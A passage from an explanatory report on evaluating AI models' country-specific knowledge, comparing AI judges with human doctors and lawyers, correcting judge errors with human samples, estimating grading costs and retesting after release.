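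*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed comparison using the answers from the Rwandan study. Five LLM judges scored the answers on the same 11 measures the doctors had used in that study. A judge counted as matching the doctors on a measure if its average score was very probably within 0.2 points of theirs.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the doctors on only four of the 11 measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight measures, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. A carefully weighted combination of the judges matched the doctors on five measures, but a simple average of all five judges matched on only one. In Kinyarwanda, most judges' scores were further from the doctors' scores, and MedGemma's changed the most.

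The judges also gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the doctors saw some bias. Combining judges can't correct an error they all make.

Answer length affected some AI judges' scores much more than it affected the doctors' scores. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher score were 1.2 times as high with the doctors, 2.6 times as high with Claude and 3.4 times as high with Gemini. Either AI judge could therefore have exaggerated the models' lead over the clinicians, whose answers were shorter.

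The doctors' scores are also imperfect, and Williams and colleagues point out that a judge may sometimes disagree with the doctors because the judge is right. They also gave the judges a fairly simple prompt without Rwandan guidelines, and better instructions might narrow the gap. They say OpenAI's HealthBench reported a judge that matched physicians on all 34 criteria it examined. HealthBench uses a checklist for each conversation, which is probably easier for a judge to apply than a rubric.

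### When the judge has the same gap

An AI judge is least reliable on the local gaps the test is meant to find, because it has probably learned from much the same text as the model it grades. If both learned Germany's old notice rule, the model will answer "two months" and the judge will mark it correct.

Suppose a model gets 5 of 100 questions about California wrong and 40 of 100 about Germany. The judge recognises 4 of the 5 Californian errors but only 10 of the 40 German ones, so it reports 96% accuracy for California and 90% for Germany. The test shows a gap of 6 points when the true gap is 35.

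*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* used people to label all 2,520 answers because an AI judge with its own default country could bring back the bias under study. Ceron and colleagues used an AI judge, but first compared it with human labels on 222 answers across their criteria. People agreed with 87% of the failures the judge reported, but the judge found only 75% of the failures that people had found.

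Giving the judge a checklist and the current local law helps because it can then compare two texts and rely less on its own knowledge. Local experts should still grade a random sample of answers from each country, since a sample from the United States alone can't reveal a judge's weaknesses elsewhere.

The sample also makes a correction possible. Suppose the German lawyers find that the judge accepts every correct answer and 75% of wrong ones. If p is the model's true accuracy and the judge reports 90%, then:

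p + 0.75 × (1 − p) = 0.90, so p = 0.60

This correction recovers the true figure, but it multiplies any error in the reported 90% by four, and it relies on the 75%, which is only an estimate. When a judge misses most local errors, paying for more human grading is better than relying on the correction.

### What the test would cost

A test for one country with 82 cases, each answered once by the model and once by a local expert, produces 164 answers. If two people grade each answer, the 328 gradings would cost about $3,000 at the Rwandan graders' rate of $9.17 per grading. The expert answers would add about $450 at the rate for general practitioners. Long business memos take more work to grade. At EuroExec's pace of five hours for six answers, 328 gradings would take about 270 hours.

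Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive judge in the Rwandan comparison, cost about $0.12 per answer, or $20 for all 164. Exam questions are also cheap. Romanou and colleagues offered contributors a base rate of $0.50 to $0.70 for each question and answer, and a program can mark the results.

A deployer with 30 countries could start by testing the model in all of them with exam questions and a judge, then pay local experts to examine the countries where it looks weak. The experts should also examine a few of the other countries, chosen at random, because a judge that shares the model's gap will make the model look strong in some countries where it is weak. They need new questions, because the country with the lowest of 30 scores probably ranked last partly through bad luck, and reusing the original questions would exaggerate its problem.

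### Testing again after release

A good result can become outdated when the law, the model, the instructions or the document collection changes. Each question should include the date someone last checked the rule. When a rule changes, the test should keep the old answer on record so that graders can recognise outdated information, such as two months' notice for the warehouse worker. For a service with retrieval, the same question shows whether the new text has reached the collection.

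When a developer replaces the model, the deployer can give the old and new versions the same questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also usefully compares two sets of answers from the same model. If the old version's German score varies by 4 points between runs, a 4-point fall in the new version is no reason for alarm. The deployer should keep some questions private, since developers may train later models on public ones.

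A fixed test can't include problems nobody has thought of, such as Penda's use of "FGC", so experts should also review real conversations, with users' consent and without identifying details. Sampling each country separately is better than drawing a simple random sample, which would contain few conversations from small countries. If one country supplies 2% of the traffic, the deployer would have to draw about 4,100 conversations at random to get 82 from it. Reviewers need the whole conversation, because the user may have named the country several messages earlier.

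Complaints are useful, but they miss errors that users can't recognize because they don't know the local rule. The deployer should also decide in advance what test results would make it act. For example, it might send all German dismissal questions to a lawyer if accuracy falls below 85%, and withdraw the feature if even one answer would have led an employer to dismiss someone without consulting the works council.
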